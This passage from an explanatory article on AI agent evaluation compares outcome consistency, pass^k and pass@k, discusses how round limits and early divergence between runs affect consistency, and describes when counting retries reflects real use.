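where *p̂* is the share of successful runs on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The invented agent that always solves the same tasks scores 1, and the one that solves every task with probability 0.6 scores 0.04. But with only five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average, because some tasks would come out as five successes or five failures by luck. Few runs therefore make an agent look more consistent than it is.

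Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and on 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Confidence ratings became more accurate and rule-breaking became rarer, while outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

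The formula may partly explain the weak progress on consistency. An agent whose success rate on a hard task rises from 5% to 50% has become more useful, but its consistency falls from 0.81 to 0. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure means little without the success rate. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

The overall reliability score also includes whether the agent takes the same actions on each run. This matters to anyone auditing the agent's work, but for most users, two different routes to the right answer are equally good. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measures is subjective and suggest leaving this one out for open-ended work.

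### Whether a short limit makes agents less consistent

Repeated runs of the same task often diverge early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task that were identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

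A short round limit may not give the agent time to recover from an unlucky start, as a generous one does. Suppose an agent is always right if it finishes. Its first query is lucky 70% of the time, and it then needs three rounds to finish. Otherwise it needs five.

| Round limit | Chance of passing | pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 70% | 34% | 0.16 |
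| 5 or more | 100% | 100% | 1 |

With a limit of three or four rounds, luck in the first round decides the result. With a limit of two, the agent always fails, so its results are consistent again. Lowering a limit that the agent isn't told about can therefore raise or lower outcome consistency, but it can never raise pass^k if unfinished work scores zero.

Some indirect evidence suggests that early differences between runs matter. In Mehta's tests, runs of Llama 3.1 70B took different actions by the second step on about half of the questions. The model's accuracy was 71.7% on those questions and 85.8% on the others. However, the questions on which runs differed may simply have been harder, and agreement at the second step poorly predicted whether the model would answer correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, runs differed that early on only 4% to 6% of questions.

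Adeniji and colleagues come closest to testing limits and repeated runs together. They gave two models 30 arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. Each model ran three times at each limit, with different calculator errors each time. With messages capped at 1,024 tokens, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved an average of 25.0 problems at 25 steps, 25.0 at 50 and 26.3 at 150. In its three runs at 50 steps, it solved 21, 27 and 27, so the results varied more between runs than between step limits. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 27 to 29 problems in every run.

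A limit of 25 steps is generous for school arithmetic, so this experiment provides little evidence about limits of three or five. *EpiBench* tested a limit of five tool calls but measured success, not consistency.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) varied the limit and measured the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded. At low limits, models trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning did no better than the original models, although both had room to improve. This measure tests whether an agent can ever find a solution, so an agent can score well while failing most of its attempts.

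No study seems to have tested this directly yet by comparing pass^k at several low limits on the same tasks. The comparison would be easy with a silent limit, because ten long runs of each task would give pass^k for every lower limit, just as one long run of each gives the capability curve.

### When to count retries

pass@k matches real use when failures are cheap and something can recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent three times and keep whatever passes. For this programmer, the invented agent that solves every task with probability 0.6 is the better one, because it will solve 93.6% of the tasks within three attempts while the other never gets past 60%. Without such a check, the agent has to choose among its own attempts, which the agents in General AgentBench did poorly. pass@k also assumes that the attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover retries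 in which the agent learns what went wrong.

Repeated runs can still be useful when nobody can check the answer. For three of the four models in Mehta's tests, accuracy was 87% to 88% on questions where three runs agreed, 6 to 14 points higher than for a single run. This left the other 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. Answering every question by majority vote raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

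pass@1 is the better guide when each request is new and the agent gets one chance at it. A company that sends 1,000 different requests to either invented agent should expect about 400 failures. The consistent agent has an advantage only if the company can learn which kinds of request it fails and give those to a person.

pass^k fits work in which the same task comes back and every failure matters, such as a report that an agent prepares each night. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 74% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure, and one that succeeds 95% of the time has a 21% chance. Rabanser and colleagues argue that such failures matter less when a person reviews the work, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant and still be unfit to work unattended.

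Retries in a benchmark also differ from those in real work because the harness normally restores the environment before each attempt. A customer service agent that sends a refund to the wrong account can't start again as if the money were still there, so pass@k would overstate how much retries help it.
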